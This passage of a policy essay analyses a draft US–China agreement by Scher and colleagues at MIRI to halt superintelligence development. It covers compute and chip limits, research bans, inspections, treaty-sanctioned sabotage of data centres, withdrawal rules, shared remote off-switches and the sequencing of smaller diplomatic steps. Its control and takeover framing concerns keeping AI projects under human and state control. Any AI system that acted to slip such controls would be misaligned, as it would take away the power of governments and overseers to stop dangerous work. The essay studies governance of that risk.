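| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

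Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so China could block a university in Ohio from training a model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either country could veto these exceptions.

The ban starts well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a successor with as much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to allow for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and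 made navies scrap dozens of large warships.

The draft's limit on chips is defensible if 10²⁴ operations is the right cap on training runs, although it would bring many university laboratories under monitoring. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four years at half their rated speed. Ten hidden groups of sixteen could do it in under five months if they worked together efficiently. The limit looks excessive when compared with the largest training runs of 2025, which used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and would take sixteen H100s almost 2,000 years at the same speed.

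### Banning research

A fixed cap allows more capable AI as methods improve, so Article VIII also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials from the member states, working in a division of the technical body, would make the agreement's hardest distinction, between restricted work to ban outright and restricted work merely to monitor.

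Scher and colleagues think gradual progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year, but sudden leaps worry them more. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself, or about two years' progress at once. A leap like that could make the cap obsolete before inspectors noticed.

American courts might object to a ban on publishing AI research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen had worked it out, and nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI publications would probably raise the question again.

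Inspectors would enforce the research ban partly by interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They also mention a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, which suggests that governments could pay AI researchers to do something else. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

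It has since become weaker. The draft lets people run existing models under fairly light monitoring because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. METR's finding that AI has helped speed up Anthropic's research suggests that this is no longer safe to assume. If the two countries signed the draft today, they would also have to control what existing models worked on, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would take more invasive measures.

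### Who can order an inspection?

Either country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Once the council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft allows up to twenty of these inspections a year in each country, almost three times the seven that the United States demanded in the talks on nuclear tests.

But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each superpower check the other with its own satellites and spies. Each would receive everything the technical body learned, and the draft borrows the ABM Treaty's protections for satellites. A veto would also look suspicious from a government that had promised to be open.

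Military data centres get an exception under which inspectors could rely more on automatic monitoring and have less physical access. Neither government would be likely to sign without it, but a military site would also be the natural place for a secret bid.

### Putting the threat in writing

Article XII would let a country act against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence of a breach or an imminent one. Except in emergencies, it should begin with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could hack the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

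This is MAIM in the form of a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but they spell this one out because it is central to making the agreement work and because a government that knows what will happen if it cheats has a clearer incentive to comply. They are thinking partly of leaders whom the danger of superintelligence alone would not deter because they wrongly expect to benefit from it. Writing the threat down also lets the members limit it.

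The second reason is the better one. Washington and Beijing each already know that the other has hackers and missiles, so a paragraph in a treaty would add little to their fear. But under MAIM each government decides for itself what counts as a bid and how forcefully to attack it. Article XII ties an attack to specific breaches and gives other countries a standard for judging it. It might also ease the legal problem discussed earlier, since members would have consented to such actions in advance. An attack on a country outside the agreement would still have to qualify as self-defence.

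The review of these actions is the weakest part. The council would examine each one and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. But it would need consensus for that too, so the United States could block a finding against its own attack on a Chinese data centre. The review would restrain smaller countries much more than the two superpowers.

The draft also makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect one. Suppose American agencies have credible but incomplete evidence of a secret Chinese training run. China can veto the inspection that would settle the matter, but the United States can sabotage the site without anyone's permission. The veto might even strengthen the American case for an attack. The two countries could correct this by letting each order a few inspections a year without the other's consent, and by requiring each to request an inspection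 before using force unless there was no time.

The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. A president whose country had just lost a data centre to Chinese missiles would face enormous pressure to respond, and would probably argue that the attack had not met the conditions.

### Leaving the agreement

A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, twice as long as under the ABM Treaty. During that year it would have to send its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment abroad, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it would still be subject to Article XII and could not build superintelligence.

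This answers the worry that a state might give notice and start an intelligence recursion the day the notice period ended. But a superpower that wanted to leave would have little reason to ship its chips abroad first. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that would stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. They left these out to keep the draft to minimal methods of deterrence. Shutdown switches would make withdrawal much harder, but they would also let a hostile government turn off a large part of its rival's economy in an unrelated crisis.

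### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither superpower was worried enough about superintelligence to sign. The preamble would also put many governments off, because it describes the signatories as alarmed that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that thought the chance was 10 per cent might want the agreement's limits but object to that description. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduced the website version as the work of people who were not policymakers or experts in international law, and called its numbers guesses.

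The authors also concede that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets. Scher compares it with the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The size of a market and the value of a company are different measures, but he is right that many more investors would fight a ban on AI.

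Technical change could make the draft agreement ineffective even if governments adopted it. Scher and colleagues believe it would have worked if adopted in 2025, but they warn that more efficient methods and more widely spread chips could undermine it. They also chose to leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke the agreement might need little time to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use.

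People who favour a shorter slowdown object that the halt could last too long. The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have spent several years successfully solving safety problems and experts broadly agree that their methods work. In that time, any country could elect or appoint a leader who wanted to withdraw. Researchers may also need more capable models to learn how to control them, and the draft would stop anyone from building those. Scher and colleagues reply that AI able to solve the hardest safety problems may already be too dangerous to trust. Both sides are guessing about models that do not exist, and a government's choice between a short pause and a long one would depend largely on which guess it believed.

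Another criticism is that careful companies would stop while a dishonest government carried on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. This problem is more serious for research on algorithms than for large training runs, which are harder to hide.

### Giving many states the switch

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control of the main decisions. A "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM would spread the power to monitor and halt AI projects among many countries. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites and develop AI there under supervision. Member states could use the resulting models for approved purposes, and their shares of computing power would take account of population and need.

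This organisation could punish a country by cutting off its access to the best models and eventually to computing power. Member states would also hold remote off-switches, which a minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could use together. In a coalition of twenty countries, any six could stop a project even if the United States and China both wanted it to continue. If the switches failed, a powerful enough state could still attack the site alone. As long as the switches and missiles worked, the organisation could not use the AI it had built to seize power.

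The MIRI draft's council needs consensus, so it may fail to stop a dangerous project. Under the multi-sovereign design, a minority of governments with off-switches may stop a harmless one. For example, six governments could threaten to turn off the world's best AI unless they got a trade deal. The design would need a rule on when governments could use the switches and a quick way to turn the chips back on.

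The multi-sovereign design would also require much more of the leading countries. The United States would hand most of its frontier computing power to an organisation it could not control, whereas under the MIRI draft it keeps its chips and a veto. The suggested model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up just over two years after the French foreign minister proposed it in 1950. But none of those six was giving up a lead in a technology it expected to decide the balance of power.

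The design would appeal more to middle powers such as France and Britain, which have little chance of winning the race and would gain a say in how it ended. They could start a smaller version among themselves. It would not restrain the United States or China, but it could test how shared off-switches work.

### What the public appeals asked for

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and ten Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, the United States and China have not agreed on any such line for the development of AI.

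The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed this too, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. So did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and tens of thousands of others. Scher and colleagues present their draft as an example of what such a ban could look like in practice.

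People who disagree about almost everything else could sign these appeals because they are short. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no limit on computing operations and gives no country the right to bomb another. Negotiators would have to settle both questions and would probably lose some supporters over each. But the signatures show that a president who wanted an agreement could find allies in both American parties.

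### Which text could come first?

In 2025 the notes to the website version advised against starting with smaller steps, because the situation was already "clearly out-of-hand". But MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the later draft from May 2026, does not expect governments to adopt the full agreement immediately. It describes a path on which they might first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels, exchange information and announce major training runs. After that, they would test verification methods together while negotiating limits. Scher and colleagues call a similar path hypothetical and do not recommend it as a plan.

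Washington and Beijing have already departed from this order by agreeing on a channel before making any public promise about AI-driven cyberattacks. The easiest text for them to sign next would therefore be a duty to report serious incidents. The joint statement on autonomous research could follow quickly if both leaders wanted it, because it would need no inspectors and resembles what Xi and Bessent have already said in public.

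The historical record is mixed on whether a modest text leads to a stronger one. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, and by 1991 they had agreed on deep cuts, with hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Limits on nuclear testing made less progress. After the partial ban of 1963, the superpowers agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996, and it has never come into force. The partial ban had ended the tests that caused most of the fallout, which probably removed much of the public pressure to end the rest.

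The joint statement is the most likely to replace something stronger. Two presidents could announce that people will always direct AI research, and voters might reasonably conclude that the problem was solved. A duty to report accidents would not give that impression. While a statement leaves only its wording, reports and lists also leave things that a later treaty could use, such as officials who know their counterparts and a count of chips that inspectors could check.

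Even the more successful nuclear path took nineteen years, which is too slow for AI. Forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues in 2025 gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research. If the two countries take the small steps first, they will have to prepare the large ones at the same time. To commit to this, they could promise in the joint statement to exchange their first lists of data centres within six months and begin joint tests of monitoring equipment within a year. A missed deadline would be obvious and would show that the statement was becoming a substitute for a treaty.
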